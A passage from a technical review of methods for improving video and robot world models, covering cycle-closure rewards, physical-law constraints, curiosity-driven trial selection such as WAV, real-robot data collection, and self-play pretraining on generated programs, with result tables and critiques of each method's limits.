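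The model could also take a shortcut by memorising when cycles reverse. If every training cycle reversed after eight clips, the model could learn to play its earlier frames backwards from the ninth clip onwards, whatever the commands. Gu and colleagues vary the cycle length to prevent this. They write the length of the rollout as n·2^Q, with n odd, and divide it into 2^k equal cycles, choosing k at random from 0 to Q − 1. A rollout of 16 clips can become one cycle of 16 clips, two of eight, four of four or eight of two. None of their experiments uses a fixed cycle length, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

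### What WorldCycle gained

CycleBench, which Gu and colleagues built to test the method, has 380 starting images and 47 sequences of actions. Some sequences retrace a path in reverse, and others repeat a cycle or join two different ones. Still others follow closed paths such as rectangles, which a model cannot complete by replaying its frames backwards. The benchmark measures distances with RoMa, a different matching network from the one used in training, and assigns the maximum distance when too few points match. However, it measures action accuracy with the same kind of evaluator as the training reward.

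The base model, WorldPlay, has eight billion parameters. WorldCompass and WorldCycle are further-trained versions of it. In the table, lower errors are better. The paper gives the errors in pixels, but values this small are more plausibly fractions of the image size.

| CycleBench measure | WorldPlay | WorldCompass | WorldCycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last frame against first, 125 frames | 0.076 | 0.038 | 0.026 |
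| Mirrored frames, 125 frames | 0.057 | 0.034 | 0.019 |
| Repeated cycles, 125 frames | 0.066 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Action accuracy, 125 frames | 0.635 | 0.829 | 0.833 |
| Last frame against first, 253 frames | 0.092 | 0.048 | 0.038 |
| Action accuracy, 253 frames | 0.695 | 0.868 | 0.878 |

The claim of "up to 44%" less drift refers to the mirrored frames at 125 frames, where the error fell from 0.034 for WorldCompass to 0.019 for WorldCycle. Accuracy barely changed, which is good evidence that WorldCycle did not reduce drift by producing little movement. On composite actions, WorldCycle raised accuracy from WorldPlay's 0.136 to 0.553. WorldCompass already reached about 0.50 without a closure reward, so most of that gain does not depend on cycles.

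At 381 frames, the evidence is weaker. The error between the last frame and the first fell from 0.302 for WorldPlay to 0.163 for WorldCycle, but accuracy rose only from 0.073 to 0.095. A model that carries out fewer than a tenth of its commands could end close to its first frame because it hardly moved. The low accuracy is also puzzling, because Wang and colleagues measured 64.3% for what appears to be the same base model at the same length, on ordinary sequences of basic commands.

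Gu and colleagues also varied the two closure rewards and their order:

| Version | Last frame against first, 125 frames | Last frame against first, 381 frames | Composite-action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPlay, no further training | 0.076 | 0.302 | 0.136 |
| Spatial reward only | 0.033 | 0.212 | 0.473 |
| Temporal reward only | 0.059 | 0.268 | 0.378 |
| Spatial, then temporal alone | 0.028 | 0.176 | 0.529 |
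| Both from the start | 0.030 | 0.180 | 0.510 |
| Spatial, then both | 0.026 | 0.163 | 0.553 |

The spatial reward accounts for most of the improvement, and the temporal reward helps more as rollouts get longer. The warm-up has a smaller effect. With the spatial reward alone, accuracy at 125 frames was 0.712, well below the 0.829 that WorldCompass reached with no closure reward. That gap is hard to explain if every version also trained on the action score.

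### More rules for movement

Returning to the start is one of several rules that camera movements obey. *World Models as Group Actions* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three: doing nothing must leave the state unchanged, an action followed by its inverse must restore it, and two ways of dividing up the same movement must lead to the same place. The third rule applies even to paths that never return. Two half-metre steps forward should lead to the same place as a single one-metre step, and this can be checked without knowing what the view from there looks like.

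They add these rules as losses on the internal states of two existing world models. On recordings from an outdoor robot, the average violation fell from 1.73 to 1.50 for one model and from 1.99 to 1.76 for the other. With only the inverse rule, the first model's violation fell to 1.58, so the other two rules also help, but most of the violation remains with all three.

A frozen model satisfies all three rules exactly, as does one that moves half as far as commanded or one that consistently mirrors left and right. More rules of this kind cannot exclude these models, because the rules specify how actions combine but not what each action does. This method gets that missing information from the usual training on recorded video, which continues alongside the new losses.

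### Events with no inverse

Pouring water, breaking a glass and denting a car have no inverse action. Gu and colleagues accept that their method does not apply to deformation, contact-rich interaction or lasting changes of state. Using it in these cases would be harmful, because rewarding a return to the starting state would favour a model in which a broken glass reassembles itself.

Even for camera movements, a closure reward works only if the scene is still. If a cyclist crosses the street while the camera turns away and back, the correct last frame differs from the first, but the reward favours a model that keeps the cyclist in place. A cycle can also close when the frames in the middle are wrong. For example, a model might add a nonexistent church around the corner and show it both on the way out and on the way back, so that every pair of mirrored frames matches.

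Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Cycle-World*, take a more optimistic view of reversibility. They train a second model to reconstruct each section of a video from the section after it, and penalise the video generator when the reconstruction fails. If eₙ is the error after section n, dₙ the reconstruction error and ε the reverse model's own error, they prove that

eₙ ≤ C(dₙ + eₙ₋₁ + ε).

The proof assumes that the difference between two present states is at most C times the difference between the pasts reconstructed from them. This fails whenever the same past can lead to different present states. For example, someone may push a closed door or leave it alone, and the resulting scenes differ although their pasts are the same. The assumption is very restrictive for a world model, whose purpose is to predict different outcomes for different actions. The proof also assumes that the reverse model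 is accurate, which is false for some events. For example, the shape of a glass can't be inferred from the puddle left when its water spilled.

### Gravity and energy

Gu and colleagues suggest that conservation laws might extend their approach to irreversible events. Physical laws can check open-ended motion. An object under a constant force has constant acceleration, so its velocities v₁, v₂ and v₃ in three successive frames satisfy v₃ − 2v₂ + v₁ = 0. A falling ball with velocities 1, 3 and 5 passes, since 5 − 6 + 1 = 0.

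In *What about gravity in video generation?*, Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train a video generator on this rule, using scenes of falling, thrown and sliding objects. The generator continues a video from four opening frames and takes no actions as input, so it is a world model only in the loose sense. A pretrained network estimates the velocities from the generated video.

Velocities that are all zero also satisfy the rule. When Le and colleagues used the rule alone, the generator made the objects disappear, which drove all velocities to zero. The acceleration error nevertheless fell by 24%, from 3.32 to 2.53, the best result of any version they tested. To keep the objects in view, they added a term that compares the generated video with a simulated one. With both the rule and this term, the acceleration error was 3.04, but the position error fell from 0.110 to 0.096, compared with 0.106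 for the rule alone. On higher drops, faster throws and steeper ramps than those in training, the combination also reduced the acceleration error from 6.15 to 5.16. As with WorldCycle, excluding an empty solution required information from outside the law.

A model may also have learned a law that it fails to apply. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, trained the world model DreamerV3 on video of a frictionless pendulum, then searched its internal state for a quantity that stays constant during each swing but differs between swings. The second condition excludes quantities that are always the same, which would otherwise look perfectly conserved. The search used no physical labels, yet the quantity it found correlated at about 0.97 with the pendulum's true energy.

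In rollouts this quantity drifted. Bao corrected the internal state at each step to restore the quantity to its starting value, without retraining the model. Over 50 steps, the prediction error fell by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in three separately trained models. Random constraints of the same form usually made predictions much worse, although the best one reduced the error by 21.9% in one of the models. The gain is small, and the test covers one pendulum with no actions. When Bao trained models on a pendulum with friction, the search found no comparable quantity, as expected, because friction drains the pendulum's energy.

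A conservation law can check predictions only where it holds. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) compares three ways of flagging bad predictions for balls bouncing in a box, using AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changes in total energy scored 0.80. Changes in momentum scored 0.50, because every bounce off a wall changes the balls' momentum even when the prediction is correct. The best check, at 0.86, compares one long prediction with two predictions of half the length, much like the rule about dividing up a movement. It uses no conservation law and also works in systems where energy and momentum are not well defined.

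## Third view: internal checks should choose which real experiments to run

The third view is that results from real trials should correct the model, and that the system's internal checks should only choose which trials to run when the number is limited. For example, nobody has a short rule for how a towel should look after a gripper closes on it, but a robot can close the gripper and film the result. The checks can be less reliable here than in SWIRL, which uses them as rewards, because a wrong reward trains the model towards an error. If a check selects the wrong trial, the robot wastes that trial but still records what actually happened.

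### Curiosity and the noisy television

In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for reaching situations that its world model predicts badly. This reward, which became known as curiosity, doesn't require anyone to define a task. Other methods estimate where the model is likely to be wrong before the agent runs a trial. Ensemble disagreement compares the predictions of several models that started training from different random weights. If one predicts that a drawer slides out and another that it stays shut, at least one of them is wrong. Count-based methods favour states the agent has rarely visited.

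Rewarding an agent for prediction error has a well-known weakness, the noisy television problem. Suppose a room contains a drawer and a television showing static. The prediction error for the drawer may start higher, but it falls as the model learns. The error for the static stays high because no model can predict it. If a pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 even after a million frames. Once the drawer's error falls below the television's, the agent gets more reward from watching the television, so it watches forever.

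Learning progress, also one of Schmidhuber's proposals, rewards the fall in error instead of the error itself. The pixel's error is the same before and after training, so it earns no reward. Disagreement among the models in an ensemble also fades with training. If each model estimates the pixel's average brightness from its own n frames, the variance among the estimates is 0.25/n, which is 0.05 after five frames and 0.0005 after 500. An agent rewarded for disagreement therefore watches the television only for a while, though that can be too long if it has only a few hundred trials. The drawback of learning progress is that an agent can measure it only after some learning has happened, so it favours places where the model has already been improving over a cupboard nobody has opened.

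### Why a model's own uncertainty fails where data are scarce

World Action Verifier (WAV), which Liu and colleagues published in April 2026, addresses another problem with these signals. An uncertainty estimate comes from the same training data as the prediction, so it is least reliable where data are scarce. That is also where it matters most, because another trial would add more there than where data are plentiful. For example, five models trained only on unbolted doors may all predict that a bolted door will open, in which case their disagreement is close to zero even though all five are wrong.

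To choose trials, a check only has to rank them: an action with a larger true prediction error should get a higher score. WAV builds this ranking from two components other than the forward model. The reasoning comes from Bayes' rule:

p(s′|s,a) = p(a|s,s′) · p(s′|s) / p(a|s).

The factor p(s′|s) is the probability of a next state when the action is unspecified. Liu and colleagues call it state plausibility, and a model can learn it from videos without action labels. An inverse model estimates the other factor, p(a|s,s′), which they call action reachability. Suppose 30% of videos that begin with a closed door show it open a moment later, and 70% show it still closed. The inverse model gives "push" a probability of 0.9 for the first change and 0.1 for the second. The products are 0.27 and 0.07. Dividing 0.27 by their sum gives a probability of 0.79 that a push opens the door, without any model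 having to predict the result of a push.

### How WAV chooses an experiment

WAV uses the two factors as separate components in a loop, rather than calculating their product. A generator trained on videos proposes several plausible futures, or subgoals. From a picture of a mug on a table, it might propose the mug further to the left, upside down or in the sink. The inverse model infers an action that would lead to each subgoal, such as "push left". The forward model predicts the result of each action, and the robot carries out the one whose predicted result is furthest from its subgoal. The inverse and forward models then train on the real outcome, and the loop continues from the new state.

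The order in which the models run matters. RLIR, the Minecraft method that rewards a world model when an inverse model can recover the commands, runs the forward model first. Liu and colleagues argue that the forward model is often the least reliable part when labelled data are scarce, and that its distorted pictures would also mislead the inverse model. WAV instead gives the inverse model a subgoal from the generator and runs the forward model last.

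The inverse model can also ignore most of the scene, because an action usually affects one object at a time. A learned mask keeps a small set of features, such as the gripper and the object it touches. The robot experiments replace this mask with a penalty on the inverse model's internal code for the action, so they don't test exactly the design the theory describes.

### What the proposition proves

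Liu and colleagues calculate how much easier it can be to infer an action than to predict a state. They assume the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus Gaussian noise: s′ = As + Ba + ξ. The state has d_s dimensions and the action has d_a. A subset of d_z state features is enough to recover the action, up to Gaussian noise.

Both models are linear regressions on n labelled transitions. A regression with D independent, standardised Gaussian inputs and noise variance ν² has an expected error of ν²·D/(n − D − 1), not counting the noise itself. The forward model has d_s + d_a inputs. The inverse model has 2d_z, because it uses the relevant features before and after the action. Let σ_s be the size of the noise in the state, σ_a the size of the noise in the recovered action, and λ the largest factor by which an action error can grow when it passes into the state.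 The average errors per state dimension are then

E_F = σ_s² · (d_s + d_a)/(n − d_s − d_a − 1)

for the forward model, and

E_I ≤ λ²σ_a² · (d_a/d_s) · 2d_z/(n − 2d_z − 1)

for the inverse model. Dividing one by the other gives Proposition 3.1:

E_F/E_I ≥ [(d_s + d_a)/(2d_z) · d_s/d_a] · [σ_s/(λσ_a)]² · [(n − 2d_z − 1)/(n − d_s − d_a − 1)].

For example, the state might have 100 dimensions and the action four, with six relevant features, 200 samples and a noise factor (the middle bracket) of 1. The first bracket is then (104/12)·(100/4), or about 216.7, and the last is 187/95, or about 1.97, so the forward model's error is at least 426 times the inverse model's. With 110 samples, barely more than the forward model's 104 inputs, the bound rises to about 4,200. With 10,000 samples the bound is still about 219, but both errors are very small.

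These ratios are large partly because the calculation averages the effect of a four-dimensional action error over 100 state dimensions, which contributes a factor of 25. It also uses the true dynamics, which WAV cannot access, to convert the inferred action into a state. The result shows that inferring an action can be far easier than predicting a scene, but not that WAV's score is 426 times as accurate as the forward model.

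The noise factor also favours the inverse model less than it appears to. In the equation for s′, noise affects every dimension equally, including the six relevant ones, so more noise also makes the action harder to recover. The inverse model gains a large advantage only if the noise doesn't affect the relevant features, as when floor tiles flicker far from the gripper. Liu and colleagues do not claim that real robots are linear or Gaussian.

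Another theorem, for a world without noise, gives conditions under which the inverse model still works in a new scene. Suppose the training data show a robot moving a knife through the air and touching an apple with its hand, but never cutting. The first cut is new to the forward model, but the arm's motion is familiar, so the inverse model can still infer the action. The theorem requires that the arm's motion depend only on the arm and the command, and that different commands produce different motions. A soft gripper can break the second requirement because several motor commands may produce motions that look the same. Stiff contact with an object breaks the first because the object pushes back on the joints. This restriction is serious because robot world models also tend to make their worst errors during contact.

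### Noise can attract WAV too

WAV compares a prediction with a randomly sampled future, so it can have its own noisy television problem. Suppose four floor tiles change colour at random at every step. The generator has learned this from videos, so it gives the tiles random colours in each subgoal. If the forward model also outputs random colours, each tile differs from the subgoal half the time. Noise can then add up to four differences to a candidate's score, while a genuine error, such as a key predicted in the wrong colour, adds only one. In a group of eight candidates where one has a genuine error, at least one of the other seven scores higher than it about 43% of the time.

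A forward model that predicts the average colour does better, because noise then adds the same amount to the score of every candidate that shows the four tiles and doesn't change their order. But an action that turns the camera towards a television still scores higher than one that turns it towards a wall, however many trials are run. Measuring the distance only on features relevant to the action would reduce the problem, but WAV applies the mask to the inverse model's inputs, not to the distance.

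WAV can waste trials even without visual noise. If the videos include people walking in and taking a mug, the generator may propose that the mug disappears. The inverse model still outputs some action, and the forward model correctly predicts that the mug stays. The large distance between the proposed and predicted outcomes then leads the robot to test a prediction that was already correct. WAV can also miss a wrong prediction. If the generator proposes that a bolted door opens and the forward model makes the same mistake, the distance is zero and the robot may never try the door.

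Liu and colleagues didn't test how WAV chooses trials when there is noise. They used rooms with up to four flickering tiles only to train and compare the two kinds of model, and found that the inverse model stayed accurate while the forward model got worse. Comparing WAV with their ideal selector, the oracle, wouldn't show whether noise misleads WAV, because the oracle picks the transitions with the largest true prediction error and so would also pick noisy ones.

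### What WAV gained

MiniGrid is a set of small grid worlds. In Liu and colleagues' version, an agent moves around, carries keys, balls and boxes, changes their colours and swaps them. Each method chose transitions from a pool of about 28,000 that the team had already recorded, so the test measures how well a method selects data, not whether an agent can reach the subgoals that WAV proposes.

Every world model started with 200 labelled transitions, and each method then added 100 in each of three rounds. The baselines chose at random, by predictive uncertainty, or by learning progress, measured as the disagreement between two successive versions of the world model. WAV and the oracle had the lowest prediction errors, averaged over five runs. Liu and colleagues report the second round, when each model had 400 transitions, because the differences were largest there. They attribute the differences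 to the pool consisting mostly of simple movements. Random choice rarely finds a swap or a colour change, and learning progress often selects transitions the model already predicts well.

WAV also had the best action-following score. This score is the number of cells that differ between the predictions for different actions, divided by the number that differ in reality. It helps detect a model that predicts the same result whatever the agent does. But a model can score well even if the wrong cells differ, so the score needs to be read alongside the prediction error.

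The robot experiments used six simulated manipulation tasks, three from RoboMimic and three from ManiSkill, with DreamerV3 as the world model. The table gives the prediction error over 32 frames in the setting with the least data, 200 trajectories. The dense inverse model is WAV without the sparsity.

| Task | Uncertainty | Learning progress | Dense inverse model | WAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 22.9 | 22.0 | 20.2 | 18.2 |
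| Lift | 20.7 | 19.6 | 18.3 | 16.4 |
| Square | 33.0 | 35.1 | 29.8 | 26.0 |
| PokeCube | 25.2 | 27.3 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| PullCube | 19.9 | 21.1 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| LiftPeg | 19.4 | 20.5 | 17.5 | 16.8 |

WAV's error is 11% to 21% lower than the error of the better of the first two methods. About half of this improvement remains without the sparsity, so checking with an inverse model helps even when the model uses the whole scene. The results are consistent across tasks, although each is an average of only three runs.

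Liu and colleagues report that WAV needs about half as much interaction data for the same accuracy. They also refined a policy inside each world model. Policies from WAV's models earned more reward than those from the baselines, but less than those from the oracle's. The headline gain of about 22% comes from a harder version of the Can task, with several objects and demonstrations of mixed quality, after adaptation on 200 trajectories. Their project page gives the policy gain as 18%. Gains were smaller on easy tasks such as Lift.

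WAV took about 40 GPU hours per robot environment, compared with 36 for the baselines. The experiments used no physical robots, so they don't show how well WAV works with worn joints, poor lighting or actions too dangerous to try. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method "still relies critically on additional environment feedback".

### Robots that collect data without a selection score

Careful selection matters less when real trials are easy to run. In *PlayWorld*, a vision-language model generates a task instruction from the camera image, and a pretrained robot policy attempts the task. Much of the variety in the robot's behavior comes from small changes in wording, such as an unusual verb. The robot can work for up to eight hours without supervision. If an object drifts out of reach, the vision-language model prompts the policy to bring it back. *PlayWorld* does not use the world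 model's errors to choose tasks.

The next table compares world models trained on different data from the same setup. It gives the perceptual error (LPIPS, lower is better) for several kinds of event.

| Event | Human demonstrations, 6 hours | Robot play, 6 hours | Robot play, 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful task | 0.084 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Slip | 0.090 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
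| Collision | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.076 |
| Deformation | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.094 |

For missed grasps, replacing demonstrations with the same amount of play cut the error by 18%, while five times as much play cut it by only another 3%. The extra play did not help with collisions. A method that picks informative trials would help most with these events, and *PlayWorld* lists such selection as future work.

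Better predictions also made the model more useful for ranking policies. Across 18 policies, success rates in the world model correlated at 0.88 with those on the real robot. Reinforcement learning inside the model raised real-world success by up to 65%. But a model trained on free play by human operators gave the worst policy evaluations, and *PlayWorld* suggests that varied data can do harm when it is unlike the policies' own behaviour. This is a problem for pure curiosity, which favours strange situations whether or not any policy will encounter them.

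One way to keep the data relevant is to collect them with the policy that needs improving. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this on a real robot arm with five kinds of task, including stacking blocks, opening books and scooping peanuts. In each of two rounds, the policy made 50 real attempts per kind of task, and the team labelled each attempt a success or a failure. The world model trained on these attempts and then generated 500 imagined attempts per kind of task. A vision-language model trained on the labels picked out the imagined successes. The policy then trained on both the real and imagined successes.

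Two rounds raised the average success rate by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy. Most of this gain came from the real attempts. Adding imagined attempts raised the success rate by 11.6 points over a policy trained only on successful real attempts, with the same number of trials.

The real failures did the most to correct the world model. Guo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded interactions in the model, 30 successes and 20 failures. A version trained only on expert demonstrations wrongly predicted success in 11 of the 20 failures. After training on the policy's own attempts, the model made that mistake only once. It also missed four of the 30 successes, up from two, so the correction made it slightly too pessimistic, but its correct predictions still rose from 37 to 45.

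The policy's mistakes determined which trials were run, without any internal check, by taking the robot into the situations where the world model was too optimistic. Liu and colleagues object that a model trained this way often performs much worse with other policies. This matters more when the model has to rank many policies than when the aim is to improve one, as it was here. No study has directly compared the two approaches on a real robot.

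### Correcting a memory instead of the weights

Retraining a model after every wrong prediction takes a lot of compute and can degrade what the model has already learned. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldEvolver, which keeps a language model's weights frozen and changes only the notes the model receives. The system predicts what a text environment will return after an action such as "open fridge 1". One memory stores real transitions and retrieves those whose actions share the most words with the new action. Another stores general rules. When a prediction differs from the real observation, a language model writes a rule to explain the mismatch, and later observations raise or lower the rule's score.

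The table shows how often Gemma-4-26B's predictions matched the real text exactly. ALFWorld contains household tasks and ScienceWorld contains simple experiments.

| Memory | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Rules only | 7.5% | 2.7% |
| Past transitions only | 47.2% | 34.7% |
| Both | 52.9% | 51.6% |
| Both, but emptied before each trajectory | 43.9% | 20.7% |

Past transitions account for most of the gain, and the rules matter more in ScienceWorld. Part of the improvement probably comes from learning the environment's exact phrasing, since a measure of similarity in meaning rose only from 67.9 to 80.1 on ALFWorld.

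WorldEvolver also has an internal check, which hides a prediction from the agent if the model gave the prediction's words a low average probability. The check affects the agent's choice of action but does not select informative experiments. With Gemma-4-26B, agents solved 164 of 448 tasks with the full system and 145 without a world model, counting two types of agent and five attempts per task. With the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, they solved 245 with the full system and 246 without a world model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stronger model can already infer most consequences of its actions. A large improvement in prediction can therefore have no effect on planning if the errors it removes were not causing failures.

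### Choosing which program to run

Software suits a test of this view because running a program is easy and gives a clear answer. *RSI-Anything* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used a world model to choose among repairs to faulty code. A fixed coding model proposed four repairs, the world model predicted how each would behave on the tests, and the system ran only the most promising one. The test results guided the next attempt, for up to three rounds. A separate set of hidden tests determined whether the final program was correct.

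The trial covered 200 programming problems, with three runs of each. Random choice succeeded in 26.0% of the 600 runs, and a verifier of the same size that did not adapt succeeded in 26.3%. The world model succeeded in 29.2% with its weights fixed and 31.2% when it also learned from the test results. All four methods ran the tests about 3.7 times per problem, so the gain came from better choices, not more feedback.

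The differences are small. The fixed world model beat the verifier by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 5.5. Learning from the results added another two points, or 12 attempts out of 600, which is less than the margin of error on the first comparison. The world model's predictions are better evidence that the model itself helped. It ranked pairs of repairs correctly 72.8% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the verifier.

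This system runs the repair its world model ranks as most likely to work, whereas WAV runs the action whose prediction looks most doubtful. Choosing the likeliest repair makes sense when the aim is to fix the program now, but it limits what the world model can learn. If the model wrongly ranks a good repair last, the system never runs that repair, so it never corrects the mistake. Cui and colleagues note that feedback from selected candidates supports conclusions only about the range those candidates cover, and their framework also allows a rule that favours uncertain candidates.

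They tested a similar approach on chemical reactions, where each trial costs more. The world model predicted the yield under different conditions, and they used each measured yield in choosing the next conditions. After 40 experiments in one set of reactions, the best yield averaged 96.2%, compared with 82.2% for Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for choosing experiments. In another set, after 20 experiments, it averaged 93.0%, compared with 87.5% for Bayesian optimisation.

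Cui and colleagues describe their system as recursive self-improvement, in which each improved version helps to produce the next. Their evidence for steady progress is a laboratory-planning policy whose score rose from 21.8% to 46.0% over five versions. All five come from a single run, so another run might progress differently. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, found that only 22% of 90 studies that call their own systems recursive evaluated two or more reruns of the whole loop. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, found few robots or other embodied agents that improve the process of improvement itself. The code experiment kept the coding model fixed while the world model learned, and Cui and colleagues say that establishing whether a policy and a world model can keep improving each other on one task will require joint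 tests over many rounds.

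## Fourth view: self-play can supply tasks and training data

A robot that picks its trials well still needs tasks worth trying. In self-play, the system also creates the tasks, so they can become harder as it improves. This approach has been most successful in board games, where results can be checked reliably with almost no effort.

### Why self-play worked in board games

The rules of chess determine who won, so a checkmate between two superhuman programs is as easy to confirm as one between beginners. A human or learned judge would eventually encounter positions it can't assess. When a program plays against a copy of itself, its opponent improves at the same rate, so the games stay close enough to learn from. Learning from play is an old idea. Ren and colleagues count Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program among the early systems in which feedback on performance changed later behaviour.

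AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself from a random start. For each position, its network outputs a probability p for every move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A tree search uses these outputs to look ahead and arrives at better move probabilities, π. Training then reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where z is the actual result of the game. (The full formula also penalises large weights.) The first term corrects the forecast, and the second moves the network's probabilities towards those from the search. AlphaZero had no learned world model, because it used the rules of the game to calculate the position after each move.

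MuZero (2019) learned a model to do this. One network converts the position into an internal state, another predicts the next internal state after a move, and a third outputs the move probabilities and the forecast. The internal state doesn't have to resemble a board, as long as it leads to correct forecasts. MuZero used this model only to choose its moves. It played the games under the real rules and trained the model on their results. If the model wrongly forecast a win, MuZero would play for it, lose the real game and correct the forecast. MuZero is therefore evidence that a world model can improve without human games, but not that it can improve from imagined results alone.

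Few tasks outside games come with such rules. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, point out that self-play has also worked where a program can check the answer, for example by running code. But a household robot often can't tell from its first view of a room which goals are possible, and no fixed rule determines whether it has achieved them.

Self-play can train either a world model or an agent that practices inside one.

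### Training a predictor on invented programs

Self-Play Pretraining (Cowsik et al., September 2026) trains the predictor. It uses two transformer networks, a generator and a learner. The generator writes short programs, a universal Turing machine (a simple computer that can in principle run any program) runs them, and the learner predicts the output one byte at a time.

The programming language has eight basic instructions, which move along a row of memory cells, change a cell by one, repeat a block, and read or output a byte. Ten more symbols abbreviate common combinations. For example, the program `+[.++]` adds one to an empty cell, then repeatedly outputs the cell's value and adds two, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Every string of symbols is a valid program because the machine ignores unmatched brackets, joins the two ends of its memory in a circle, and stops any program that runs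 too long.

The machine's output is correct by definition, so this system doesn't have to check it for truth, but it needs a way to tell which sequences are worth learning. A program can output random bytes or nothing but zeros, and a model would learn little from either.

### How the generator's reward excludes noise

The generator's reward in round e for a program with output y is

r = |⟨∇L(y; θₑ), P ⊙ (θ_⌊e/2⌋ − θₑ)⟩|.

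θₑ is the learner's current weights, and θ_⌊e/2⌋ is its weights halfway through the training so far. The gradient ∇L describes how changing each weight would affect the prediction error on y. P rescales each weight by the optimiser's current step size for it. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The reward is therefore high when learning y would change the same weights that the learner has been changing over the second half of its training so far.

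Suppose the learner has two weights and P is 1 for both. Since the halfway point, the first weight has fallen by 2 and the second has stayed the same, so the difference is (2, 0). A sequence that extends a familiar pattern might have the gradient (0.5, 0.1), for a reward of 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1. A sequence the learner already predicts perfectly has the gradient (0, 0) and a reward of 0. Noise can have a large gradient, such as (0, 0.5), but its reward in this example is also 0 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.

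Noise gets little reward because each random sample's gradient points in a different direction. Over many rounds these gradients mostly cancel, whereas a pattern shared by many programs changes the same weights in the same way each time. In a network with a million weights, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any fixed one has an average absolute value of only about 0.001. This holds in typical cases but isn't guaranteed. Because the reward uses the absolute value, it is also high for a sequence that would reverse the learner's recent changes. Keeping the sign instead gave slightly better predictions on text and C code, but worse ones on the other seven structured datasets.

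Two further measures keep the generator from producing the same few programs. A penalty keeps its output close to that of a random program writer that favours short programs, and each round uses a mix of new programs, earlier ones and small mutations of successful ones.

Cowsik and colleagues tested several rewards with one-million-parameter learners. The table shows each learner's error, in bits per byte, on natural data it never trained on. Guessing uniformly among the 256 possible byte values has an error of 8 bits per byte.

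| Generator's reward | Web text | Speech, 8-bit | Melodies | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with changes since halfway | 5.34 | 2.27 | 2.20 | 5.96 |
| The same rewards, shuffled among programs | 5.96 | 2.91 | 3.26 | 7.14 |
| Alignment with the latest step only | 6.39 | 3.39 | 3.35 | 7.22 |
| Actual fall in error after one step | 7.40 | 3.67 | 4.14 | 7.59 |
| No generator, random programs | 7.75 | 3.93 | 7.09 | 7.83 |
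| Reward with its sign reversed | 10.62 | 7.67 | 11.00 | 10.59 |

The fall in error after one step is the most direct measure of learning progress, yet it did much worse than alignment over a long period. Some training runs with it failed outright, which raised its average error. Shuffled rewards carry no information about which program was useful, but the learner still did far better with them than with random programs. On text, shuffling kept about three quarters of the improvement. The content of the reward therefore explains only part of the gain, and the experiments don't identify what explains the rest. None of the versions rewards difficulty, so the table doesn't show how much harm noise would have done.

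### Scaling on natural data

The main result concerns what happens with more computing power. For each dataset, Cowsik and colleagues fitted the error L to the compute C with

L(C) = E + A·C^(−b),

where E is the error that remains however much compute the system uses. On web text b was 0.123, so ten times as much compute removes about 25% of the error above E. The next table compares these exponents with published ones for models that trained directly on natural data.

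| Data | Self-play | Training on natural data |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Images | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

A higher exponent means that the error approaches its floor faster, not that the predictions are better, and the floor is higher for self-play. The small learner's 5.34 bits per byte on text is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 40 characters. Cowsik and colleagues explain the results by separating structure that many kinds of data share, such as repetition and nesting, from facts about one particular world. Self-play on invented programs can supply more of the shared structure, but they accept that the facts, such as whether a particular door is bolted, have to come from contact with that world.

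The team used text and DNA to choose the training settings, so images, speech and music provide a cleaner test of transfer. On these, self-play beat training on sequences from hand-designed grammars, though the grammars did better on text and code. Models trained on random programs in the same language improved far more slowly on all of them. By round 512, the generator had written programs for Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences, none of which appeared among 164 million random programs. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so we don't yet know whether the trend continues at the size of a useful world model.

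Self-play also made later training on natural data faster. A model that started from the self-play weights converged after 320 million tokens of environmental sound, compared with 496 million from random weights. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. By the end of training, the difference in error had narrowed considerably, and the comparison leaves out the compute spent on self-play. This suggests using self-play to prepare a model for natural data rather than to replace that data.

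### Learning transitions from an agent's own games

Unlike Self-Play Pretraining, which has no actions, SPA teaches a language model to predict what its own actions will do. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls the method self-experience. It is self-play only in a broad sense, because a single agent plays existing puzzles, with no opponent or proposer.

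The agent first plays Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), FrozenLake (crossing a grid without falling into holes) or Sudoku. At each turn it writes down the current state, a plan, a prediction of the next state and an action, and the game carries out the action. Before training, SPA replaces the agent's descriptions of both states with the true ones from the game, but keeps its plan and action. For example, if the agent predicts that a box will move but a wall blocks it, the corrected record shows the box where it was. The agent trains on these corrected records and then learns to win through ordinary reinforcement learning.

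SPA also adds the coordinates of important objects to the puzzle's text, because language models have difficulty reading a grid of symbols. The table gives the success rates for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 25.6% | 22.1% | 0.0% |
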